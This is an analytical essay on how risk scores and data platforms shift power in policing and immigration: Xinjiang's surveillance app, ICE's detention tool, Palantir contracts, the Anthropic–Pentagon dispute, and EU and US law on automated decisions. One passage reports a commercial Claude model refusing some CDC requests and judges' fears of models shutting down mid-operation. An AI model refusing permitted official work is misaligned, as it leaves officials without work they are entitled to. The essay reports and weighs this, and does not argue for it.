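In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, police used flags from their Integrated Joint Operations Platform to select people for mass investigation and internment. The platform combined personal files with data from checkpoints, phones and other sources. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app connected to it for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that the app listed 36 types of people for officers to watch. The behaviours it treated as suspicious included avoiding the front door, seldom talking to neighbours and using too much electricity. Some rules were very simple. For instance, officers were to investigate anyone driving a car registered to another person. The app sent officers these tasks and collected their reports.

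The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked directives in November 2019 as the *China Cables*. One bulletin covers a week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what the bulletin calls education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Under the directives, officers had to investigate each person individually and send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for training. An officer who found no evidence against someone therefore still had a reason to intern them. The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres and has dismissed the documents as fabricated.

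The case shows that crude rules can do enormous harm when a flag is enough for people to lose their freedom and no independent body can review it. Party leaders had already chosen mass internment and the platform helped officials carry it out, so the case does not show that similar software would lead to internment elsewhere. According to Human Rights Watch, many of the surveillance practices it described appeared to break Chinese law, but people in Xinjiang had no independent court that could enforce that law against the police. In the United States, researchers forced DHS to release the RCA's rules and a judge ruled against ICE. Those protections worked slowly and incompletely, but they are a real difference between the two systems.

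### From front-line staff to central designers

In both countries, a change made at headquarters could affect thousands of people the designers would never meet. This authority stayed within the state because the agencies' own staff wrote the RCA's rules and built the Hurricane Score. It may not stay there when a private company supplies the system.

Scholars disagree about how much authority ICE's officers lost. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, conclude that officers determined to detain people defeated attempted reforms from above, and that by 2019 ICE was detaining almost everyone without bond, whatever their risk level. Hausman's results seem to conflict with this, since officers followed the tool when headquarters changed it. His figures on overrides help reconcile the two accounts. Before June 2017, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations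 to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain.

Headquarters could therefore increase detention by changing the software, but it had much less success in getting officers to release people. Central designers gain authority over front-line staff most easily when they ask for what staff already want to do. Officers who want to be more lenient than the rules may find it harder to act on their own judgement, particularly if their supervisors can overrule them.

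### From legislatures and courts to agencies that define "risk"

Congress allows officials to release many of the people ICE arrests, and under federal regulations the decision depends on whether a person would be dangerous or fail to appear at a hearing. An agency has to define those broad terms more precisely, and a points table can do that more consistently than thousands of officers can. But a points table also lets the agency call something a risk because it is a political priority.

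Evans and Koulish found that the RCA software could score a drink-driving charge as highly as murder when it recommended whether to detain someone. When it recommended how secure the detention centre should be, it removed the extra points and treated drink-driving as a minor or moderate offence. The designers evidently gave the charge extra weight because it was an enforcement priority, not because they thought drunk drivers were as dangerous as murderers.

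The RCA software also wrongly treated deportation charges related to domestic violence as grounds for mandatory detention, which Congress had not done. ICE told people with these charges that they could not ask an immigration judge to review their detention, although the law allowed them to. Judges who did hear such requests never saw the RCA's results or rules, so they could not check how ICE had assessed the risk.

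DHS also decides how risky its own software is. US government rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, and in July 2026 the department removed CBP's mobile identity tool for travellers from that category. FedScoop found that DHS gave no reason and deleted its existing description of the safeguards. DHS also chooses which systems to disclose. Mackler reports that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

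An agency can claim this kind of authority without any software. Villagran (2026) reports in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* that by September 2026 hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the Trump administration's "mandatory detention" policy for immigrants, and that the Supreme Court looked likely to have the final say. If the administration wins, officials will not decide whether to release the people the policy covers, so risk scores will be of little use in those cases.

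### From one agency's purpose to another's

Much of the RCA's information came from records that other bodies had made for their own purposes. The software counted criminal charges that prosecutors had dropped, but not dismissed ones. When a prosecutor dropped a weak charge, the criminal case ended, but the charge could still help keep the person in immigration detention.

Gang labels had an even greater effect. ICE officers could record someone as a gang member on the word of a prison warden or an untested informant. In one training example, a man had belonged to a gang as a teenager but had since distanced himself to support his siblings. Under the manual, officers had to give him the same points as an active member. From February 2015 a gang label added nine points, enough to classify someone as a high risk to public safety and produce a recommendation of detention without bond. A warden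 may have good reason to act on a rumour when deciding which prisoners to keep apart, but a rumour is poor grounds for detaining someone.

Shared data can also correct mistakes, and an officer deciding whether to release someone should know if that person has been convicted of murder. The danger is that a record carries more weight in its new use than its creators had reason to expect. The University of Michigan's science and public policy programme, STPP (2026), reports that DHS now gathers residents' information from many separate government databases. Mackler argues that a model built for immigration enforcement could be used on citizens by changing only the data. This is technically true, but citizens have stronger legal protections and could challenge the model's use more easily.

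### When central rules restrain officers

Before ICE had a national tool, an arrested person's chance of release depended heavily on which office handled the case. Central rules can reduce that kind of arbitrariness. Hausman cites Mummolo's research on the New York City police. After the department required officers to write more about each street stop, they made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches found contraband. This shows that an instruction from headquarters can make front-line officers more careful, although the change involved no algorithm.

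A score can restrain officers in a similar way if they have to explain why they treated someone more harshly than it recommended. The original RCA required an explanation when officers rejected a recommendation to release someone, but it recommended release for fewer than one in 100 people. Officers still rejected most of those recommendations, so having to give a reason did little to deter them. For the requirement to restrain officers, someone with the power to reverse their decisions also has to read the reasons.

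Scoring also creates evidence. The New York plaintiffs could show that ICE was detaining people whom its own tool rated low risk. Without those ratings, ICE could much more easily have said that its officers had judged each person to be dangerous. The points tables also show exactly when a date of entry began to count for more than a history of absconding, whereas a change in officers' unwritten habits would have left no such record.

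Outsiders saw that record only because researchers spent more than six years obtaining it, and Evans and Koulish have since put the rules and training files online. ICE could have published each new version of the points on the day it took effect and given detained people their own scores. Secrecy would have been hard to defend on security grounds, since nobody can improve their score by changing the date they entered the country or erasing a conviction. Headquarters could still have set the rules, but lawyers could have challenged the 2017 change within days.

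## How much authority passes to the companies that supply the systems?

ICE could change its detention recommendations across the country with a single update because its own staff wrote the rules. An agency that buys its software may have to ask a company for such a change, then wait and pay for it. The company gains some influence over how officials with the power to arrest and detain people do their work, although it has no such power itself.

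The best-known supplier of this kind is Palantir, the American data company behind ICE's ELITE tool. Its main product for police and intelligence services, Gotham, joins records from separate databases so that investigators can search them together and see links between people, phones, vehicles and addresses. In 2025 the US Army agreed terms for buying up to $10 billion of Palantir's software over ten years, and NATO bought a version of the company's military platform, Maven. Biselli and Kurz (2026), in *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa*, report that European armed forces, police and health services also use Palantir's software, but that many countries are looking for alternatives.

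### What a contract can and cannot fix

Someone has to design the categories for a platform that joins databases. If the designer links any two people who have shared an address in the past five years, for example, a student will appear on the screen beside a former flatmate whom police have since arrested. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) argues that on platforms such as Gotham the technology increasingly helps determine which patterns look suspicious and which investigations follow. A contract can require the agency to approve every category and allow its own staff to change them, but it can't ensure that anyone notices a harmful default setting. Agencies also make bad choices on their own, as ICE did with its points for drink-driving.

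The supplier's engineers usually understand the software better than the officials who use it. German ministers must answer to parliament for what their departments do, and Nicklas (2026) warns in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that this duty becomes empty if they know too little about the software. An agency can demand manuals, training and answers to its questions, but if none of its staff can judge those answers, it must rely on the company's word about its own product until it hires people who can.

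Secrecy is easier to negotiate, at least before the agency signs the contract. The agency can insist on the right to inspect the source code, have outsiders test it and disclose the results to a court. Source code alone reveals little about a learned model, so the testers also need to run cases through the model. These rights help only if the agency uses them, and Spain's interior ministry passed up even a free audit of VioGén.

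Suppliers can also set terms that forbid some uses of a product. A contract can stop a supplier from tightening those terms before the contract ends, but can't oblige the supplier to renew it.

The difficulty of switching may give a supplier its most lasting power over a customer. Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain why police accept this risk. Their computer systems have grown complicated over many years, they face pressure to analyse data faster, and a ready-made platform solves the problem quickly. The police then come to depend on the supplier, its technology and everything that develops around it.

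Suppose a police force pays its supplier €5 million a year and a rival offers an equally good system for €4 million. Moving the records, retraining officers and running both systems for a while would cost €8 million. Over five years, staying costs €25 million and switching costs €28 million, so the force stays. The supplier could raise its price to €5.6 million a year before switching became cheaper.

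If the original contract requires the supplier to hand over the data in an open format and help with the switch, switching might cost only €3 million. The force would then save €2 million by leaving. But no clause can remove the whole cost, because officers will have built their habits and procedures around the old system.

### Palantir's reply

Palantir tells its critics that it sells software rather than data, and that its customers control both the data and the decisions. Police load their own records, choose who may search them and decide whom to investigate. In the language of EU data protection law, the police force is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the company is at most a "processor", which follows the force's instructions.

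When the police own the records and make the decisions, Palantir's staff do not choose suspects, and responsibility rests with a public body that citizens can take to court. This does little to address worries about expertise and the cost of leaving, since the force may still be unable to afford another system. Control over decisions also means less when the software helps to select the cases.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the company's ambitions. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) write in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that Palantir wants to become the "operating system of the state", and that its software quickly becomes indispensable wherever agencies use it. They add that efficiency can itself weaken the rule of law. When an investigator has to ask another office for a file, someone there can ask why she needs it. A platform that opens every file at once removes that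 check along with the delay. The supplier's contract can't restore the check unless the police or the legislature want it restored.

### The German ruling and what followed

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found laws in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional because they let police automatically analyse their stored data on grounds that were too weak. Hesse's police were already using Palantir's software. The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own.

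The court reasoned that combining records the police already hold can reveal things no single record shows, so the analysis intrudes on people's rights separately from the original collection. The intrusion is greater when the police analyse more data or when the method has fewer limits. Searching everyone's records for suspicious patterns intrudes more than looking for a named suspect's contacts, so the police need stronger grounds for it. The court did not ban Palantir or automated analysis.

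Bergemann and Kinz (2026) note in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that the court explained in detail how legislators could limit the intrusion, and they find it hard to understand why legislators have done so little with the advice. They emphasise the choice of databases. A state parliament could, for instance, exclude the records of witnesses and crime victims from the analysis, whichever company supplied the software.

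Some authorities have bought systems before the law allowed their use. In March 2025 the police in Baden-Württemberg signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth about €25 million, but the state parliament did not pass a law allowing them to use the product until that November. By then, rejecting the law would have meant paying for software the police could not use, an uncomfortable position for a legislature that is supposed to decide whether to grant the power at all.

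Draft federal laws would let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police use automated analysis, as police in several states already do. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the drafts leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. Brüning criticises a related draft for criminal investigations, which sets low thresholds and does not require a judge's approval. Passing these laws would make it possible for the federal government to buy from Palantir, but would not commit it to doing so.

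North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state and an established Palantir customer, is replacing the company's software with a German supplier's, Bech-Nielsen (2026) reported on 25 November in *Tysk politi dropper kontroversiell Palantir- krigsprogramvare*. The decision is evidence that police can get out of such a contract. What the change costs and whether investigators can still do the same work afterwards will be a better measure of their dependence.

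Other European governments are also divided over Palantir. An internal Swiss army assessment advised against using the company, partly because it could not rule out that US authorities would gain access to the data. France's domestic intelligence service hired Palantir after the 2015 Paris attacks and renewed the contract for three more years in December 2025, although officials had long wanted a French replacement.

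### When the supplier sets the limits

In 2026 Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the language model Claude, would not let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for everything it wanted. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

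That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

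Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

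Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The restrictions on the use of its models were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means of vetoing an operation. Once the department had installed a model, Anthropic could not see how staff used it, alter it or shut it down. It could influence only later versions, each of which the department tested before use.

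The department's strongest evidence of an attempted veto is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If his account is accurate, commanders had good reason to object, because they cannot plan an operation around a phone call to a supplier. But the arrangement would still have depended on the department keeping its word.

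### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. By November 2026 the government's measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | District court blocked it |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | District court blocked it; the government had conceded that no statute authorised it |
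| Designation under a procurement law first passed in 2011 | District court struck it down on 27 August |
| Exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law | Appeals court upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In the district court, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also held that the older law concerned covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on contract terms. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although the department's regulations assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Officials had called something a risk when they disliked it for other reasons, as with the drink-driving points in ICE's tool.

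A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had kept working with it until the company rejected a contract term. The judges therefore concluded that the refusal caused the department to act. Lin had reasoned similarly about the restrictions, which had been in place for two years while the department praised the company. She thought Anthropic's public criticism, rather than the restrictions, explained the punishment. The refusal and the publicity came to a head in the same week, so it is hard to separate their effects using the dates alone.

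The appeals court majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In one milder case, in 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. A model's training can therefore lead it to obstruct an official even if nobody at the company intervenes. But that risk is not unique to Anthropic. At the hearing in May, one of the majority judges called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier in itself than other such models.

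The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the company's reading of the law, saying that the majority relied on a dictionary when the threats Congress described were different. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's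 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

### Who should decide what the state may do?

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the president and the Congress that makes the laws, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers to add their own prohibitions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of technology that military missions depend on.

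This argument is strong when the law is clear and a court can enforce it, but weaker when the executive decides for itself, often in secret, what counts as lawful. Anthropic argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Border Patrol's plate readers are an example. Anyone may see a car on a public road, but rules based on that fact were not written for software that could search millions of sightings for unusual journeys.

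Anthropic gave two reasons for refusing, and they deserve different weight. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a claim that a manufacturer is well placed to make and the department can test. It also said that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company has no special expertise on that question, though it doesn't need any to decline work it considers wrong.

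A supplier can refuse to take part in a practice without preventing it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If one of them offers an equally good model, the surveillance can go ahead without Anthropic. A company's rules can also change with its managers or its finances. People who want to prevent mass surveillance or autonomous killing therefore need a law that binds every department and supplier, as do officials who want a firm democratic basis for allowing them.

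A supplier's refusal matters more when few other companies can do the work. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and after the designation the government continued to discuss using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. Other vendors may therefore have been less able to replace Anthropic than he suggested.

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. They still disagree about whether the government may also exclude a company that refuses its terms from other firms' military contracts. The appeals court majority regards this as removing a security risk, while Lin regarded the measures before her as punishment.

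### A private firm or a foreign state?

European debates about Palantir often combine two worries that need different remedies. One is that a public body depends on a private company, which would be true even if the company were domestic. The other is that the company is subject to another country's laws and government. Only the second concerns sovereignty in the sense of independence from foreign control.

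Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff insist that digital sovereignty is a problem whatever country the supplier comes from, because any proprietary system can change police work from within. In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, Kelber (2026) sees power moving from citizens to the state and from the state to private firms, and considers firms outside Europe the worst case. He wants open systems that outsiders can check and that are subject only to European law. Openness would address dependence on the firm, and the legal requirement would address dependence on a foreign state.

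| Measure | Dependence on a private firm | Dependence on a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Run American software on the police's own servers | Remains | Smaller, but updates still come from a US company |
| Buy from a domestic company | Remains | Mostly ends, unless the company uses foreign services or gets a foreign owner |
| Use open-source software that several firms can maintain | Much smaller | Depends on who maintains it and where it runs |
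| Have the agency's own staff build it | Mostly ends | Mostly ends |

The location of the servers matters partly because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that allows American authorities to demand data from US service providers even when the data are stored abroad. A company that holds none of its customer's data has little to hand over, but it may still have to stop sending updates if the US government orders it to.

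The Anthropic dispute makes the second danger more plausible. Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against an American company if it did not help during the phase-out of its products, and Hegseth considered compelling it to supply Claude on his terms. A government willing to press a domestic supplier this hard might also press one to withdraw a service from a foreign police force. This is an inference, and European governments have to weigh the risk against the cost of replacing software that works.

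Building software in-house also carries risks, as when ICE secretly changed its detention tool. For North Rhine-Westphalia, a German supplier should reduce the risk of interference by the US government. The state will still need the right to inspect the new software, staff who understand it and an affordable way to leave the supplier.

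## When does the law treat a risk score as the decision?

An agency can negotiate for the right to test and inspect a supplier's software, but a legislature can make such safeguards compulsory for every agency and supplier. In Europe and the United States, many of these safeguards depend on whether a machine made the decision or only informed the person who did. If a machine made it, the person affected may have a right to human review, and the agency may have to test the software and offer an appeal. The agency may owe none of this if a person made the decision, even if the software influenced it just as much.

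Suppose customs officers in an EU country use a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each arriving air passenger is to carry drugs. The model uses airlines' booking data and flags everyone who scores above 0.7. Marta, who booked two days before her flight and paid in cash, scores 0.82. An officer opens her file, agrees with the flag after 30 seconds and asks colleagues to search her luggage. They find nothing, but by then she has missed the last train home. The officer's unit agrees with 95% of the flags it receives. Whether the software "decided" to search Marta depends on which law applies.

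### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Two EU data protection laws passed in 2016 restrict decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most organisations, gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make these decisions if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it.

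The other law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and customs work against crime. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person or have an adverse legal effect, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception here, which makes sense because a suspect is rarely free to refuse. Neither law covers national security.

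A search that makes someone miss a train may well count as a significant effect, so Marta's case under the Directive depends on the word "solely". Under guidance on the GDPR that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision can count as solely automated even if a person took part in it, so an agency cannot avoid the rule by paying someone to click "agree". For human review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

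An officer who spends 30 seconds on a file probably fails that test, but the guidance sets no minimum time and no maximum rate of agreement. The unit's 95% agreement rate is not enough to show whether its officers fail the test, since they could in principle agree that often after reading every file properly. The judge in Dane County matched the bail formula in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation.

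### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by putting a person at the end of the process. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

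The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so that it can include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost everyone whose score was too low. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender would have had to explain it without knowing how it was calculated. The Court therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

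This test concerns how much a score influences the outcome, which an organisation's own records can help to show. Marta's score looks like the decision under this test, because officers act on such scores 95% of the time. A VioGén risk level does too, because Spanish officers reportedly keep the level the system assigns 95% of the time.

But the ruling interprets the GDPR and concerns a private company that supplied scores to lenders. Courts could extend it to the police because the Law Enforcement Directive uses very similar wording. They might decline, however, because a customs authority that computes its own scores can explain them, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. The Court also did not say how strongly a score must influence a decision for the ruling to apply.

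Even if Marta's score counted as the decision, it could still be lawful. Her government would need a law that authorised automated decisions of this kind and gave her at least the right to human intervention.

### Laws that require a person

The EU's passenger-data directive leaves less room for argument because it requires national units to have a person review each match individually before they pass it on. The Court of Justice specified what this review involves in its 2022 ruling in case C-817/19. Governments must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for checking that a match is right and does not discriminate. Reviewers must keep records that allow others to check their work. If a reviewer and the computer disagree, the authorities must give priority to the reviewer's conclusion.

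Because the directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria, the Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that if nobody can tell why such a program flagged someone, that person may have no effective remedy in court.

The wording does not obviously exclude a model that engineers train once, test and then freeze, because such a model can't change its own weights after a person has approved them. But if the model is a large neural network, nobody may be able to explain why it flagged a particular person, and the Court's concern about remedies still applies. If the model that flagged Marta updates itself without human approval, using it is unlawful however carefully the officer reads her file. If a person approved a fixed version, the authority would still have to justify a 30-second review.

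The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will divide the work between computers and officials differently. Visitors who don't need a visa will have to apply online before travelling to most of Europe. Software will compare each application with police and border databases, a watch list, and screening rules that combine details such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation.

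1. If the software finds no match, it issues the authorisation automatically.
2. If it finds a match, staff at Frontex, the EU border agency, check whether the match is correct. If it is not, the software issues the authorisation.
3. If the match is correct or doubts remain, officials in a member state assess the application. The regulation forbids them to decide automatically on the basis of a matching risk indicator.

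A computer can therefore approve a traveller, but only a person can refuse one. This protects applicants from automated refusal, the more harmful decision, but it also means that no official reviews the people whom the rules miss. An applicant who is wrongly matched may still wait days or weeks for an answer that others get within minutes, and miss her trip, even if nobody refuses her.

ETIAS is not in operation, so there is no evidence yet of how carefully officials will assess the matches. *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU postponed it indefinitely in August. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported on 14 October that ETIAS still had no confirmed launch date and that the application portal was not open.

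### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates systems by their purpose rather than by who made the decision. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. The ban does not cover predictions about places, or systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

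In Article 5, "solely" describes the information behind the prediction, whereas in data protection law it describes how much of the decision a machine made. An officer's agreement therefore would not make a banned score lawful. Marta's score evaluates how she booked and paid, which is a form of profiling, and nothing linked her to a crime. The customs authority could point out that a cash payment is an objective fact, but it isn't directly linked to drug smuggling. The authority's position therefore looks weak, although a court might disagree.

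The Act also lists "high-risk" uses, which are lawful under certain conditions. They include assessing the security risk of people who enter the EU and profiling people during criminal investigations. A supplier can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence decisions. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the argument that Marta's score merely informs an officer would fail.

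Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. An agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must separately confirm a match, although the law can waive this for police and border work. These rules let a reviewer disagree with the system, but they don't ensure that she spends more than 30 seconds on a case.

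Agencies do not have to comply with these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing and border control, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As passed in 2024, the Act also gives AI in the EU's own large border databases until the end of 2030 to comply if it is in use before August 2027. ETIAS could qualify if it starts operating before then.

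The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. If an intelligence service had flagged Marta for such a purpose, neither the Act nor the two data protection laws would have applied, and she would have had to rely on national law, which can still protect people. Germany's constitutional court, for example, treated police data analysis as an intrusion in itself, regardless of who decides what to do with the results.

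### "A principal basis" in the United States

For US civilian agencies, the most important test comes from a White House memorandum, not a statute. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A use of AI is high-impact if the agency relies on the output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

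An agency has to test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, and have that assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. It must also monitor the results, train staff and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If it can't meet these requirements, it has to stop using the AI.

OMB's memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In law enforcement, these include assessing the risk individuals pose, identifying suspects, forecasting crime and tracking vehicles over time in public spaces. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. OMB can ask to see the explanation, but the memo gives the people affected no way to challenge it.

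The phrase is "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", and Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that an output needs to be only an important factor in a decision, not the main one. Under M-25-21, a use can also be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't rule out the label just by pointing to a reviewer. But OMB does not define how important a factor has to be. The presumption that listed uses are high-impact is also partly circular, since it covers only those in which the AI serves as a principal basis.

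Some systems fall outside the test. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply the high-impact safeguards. The memo's definition of AI also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people. That would exclude a points table like the one ICE used to recommend detention, however much the table influenced officers.

### How Homeland Security classified its tools

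DHS listed 238 uses of AI in its January 2026 inventory. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, reports that the department classed 55 as high-impact and 134 as not high-impact. It presumed that the other 49 were high-impact but determined that they were not. DHS therefore ruled out 47% of the 104 uses that it had either classed as high-impact or presumed to be. According to Nextgov, 35 of the 86 law enforcement uses were high-impact.

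FedScoop found that many of the 49 belonged to CBP and ICE. DHS's usual reason was that the technology supported a decision but was not its principal basis. This reason can exempt an agency from disclosure as well as from the safeguards. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report on testing, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed uses that they have determined to be high-impact.

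DHS interpreted the phrase in a similar way under President Biden, whose budget office used it in an earlier memo. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) found that in 2024 the department first classed 33% of its AI uses as affecting rights or safety, then cut the share to 20% after downgrading several immigration tools. The average at other agencies was 13%. The comparison with other agencies is less favourable to DHS than it looks, because few other civilian agencies arrest and detain so many people.

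DHS revised the inventory in July 2026. Besides downgrading the CBP identity tool without explanation, it reclassified a database that immigration officers search when they screen visa applicants, describing it as an advanced search function. It also raised one tool to high-impact, the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", which is used in screening. FedScoop reports that DHS considered an appeal process "not applicable" to this tool, although a critic said the tool could lead to someone losing the freedom to travel.

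ICE's tool for analysing number plates returned to pilot status but kept its high-impact label. DHS deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards, which had all been marked "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB also wants people to be able to opt out of a pilot where possible, but that is unlikely to be practical for drivers on a public road.

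A high-impact label does not guarantee protection either. In January, ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, had the label and had been in use for eight months, but it still had no finished impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process. OMB had given agencies until 3 April to put the safeguards in place. The July inventory included most of the entries that had been missing for high-impact tools, but it does not show whether agencies had met the deadline or only reported late.

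### ELITE and the surveillance towers

The most disputed of the 49 is ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE has used since June 2025. DHS explains in its inventory entry for the tool, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, that a language model extracts addresses from documents that are slow to read by hand, such as warrants and criminal records. Officers then review the leads and check the sources before deciding what to do. DHS concludes that the output is "limited to normalized address data" and is not a principal basis for enforcement.

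The department has a reasonable case. An officer who copies an address from a warrant is not deciding to arrest anyone, and it is not obvious that the same copying amounts to a decision when software does it. M-25-21 also applies only to the part of a system that uses AI. If every tool that contributed to an arrest counted as high-impact, agencies would have to write impact assessments for ordinary search software and might give less attention to the dangerous systems.

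Journalists describe a more powerful tool. ELITE's map of possible targets includes a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their address, according to a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media and cited by Hendrix. 404 Media's *ELITE the Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid* reports that some addresses come from the federal health department. Palantir's map may not use AI, in which case DHS could describe the AI accurately while saying little about what officers do with the whole system.

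Even the narrower description does not fully support DHS's conclusion. If the model extracts a wrong address and officers go there, the address was a principal basis for where they went, and their visit will have a significant effect on the family inside. DHS relies on officers to check the source first, but the officer who testified about the Oregon raid did not know what data his ELITE lead was based on. We can't tell from one officer's testimony how often this happens, but ICE could find out by counting how many leads officers compare with the original document.

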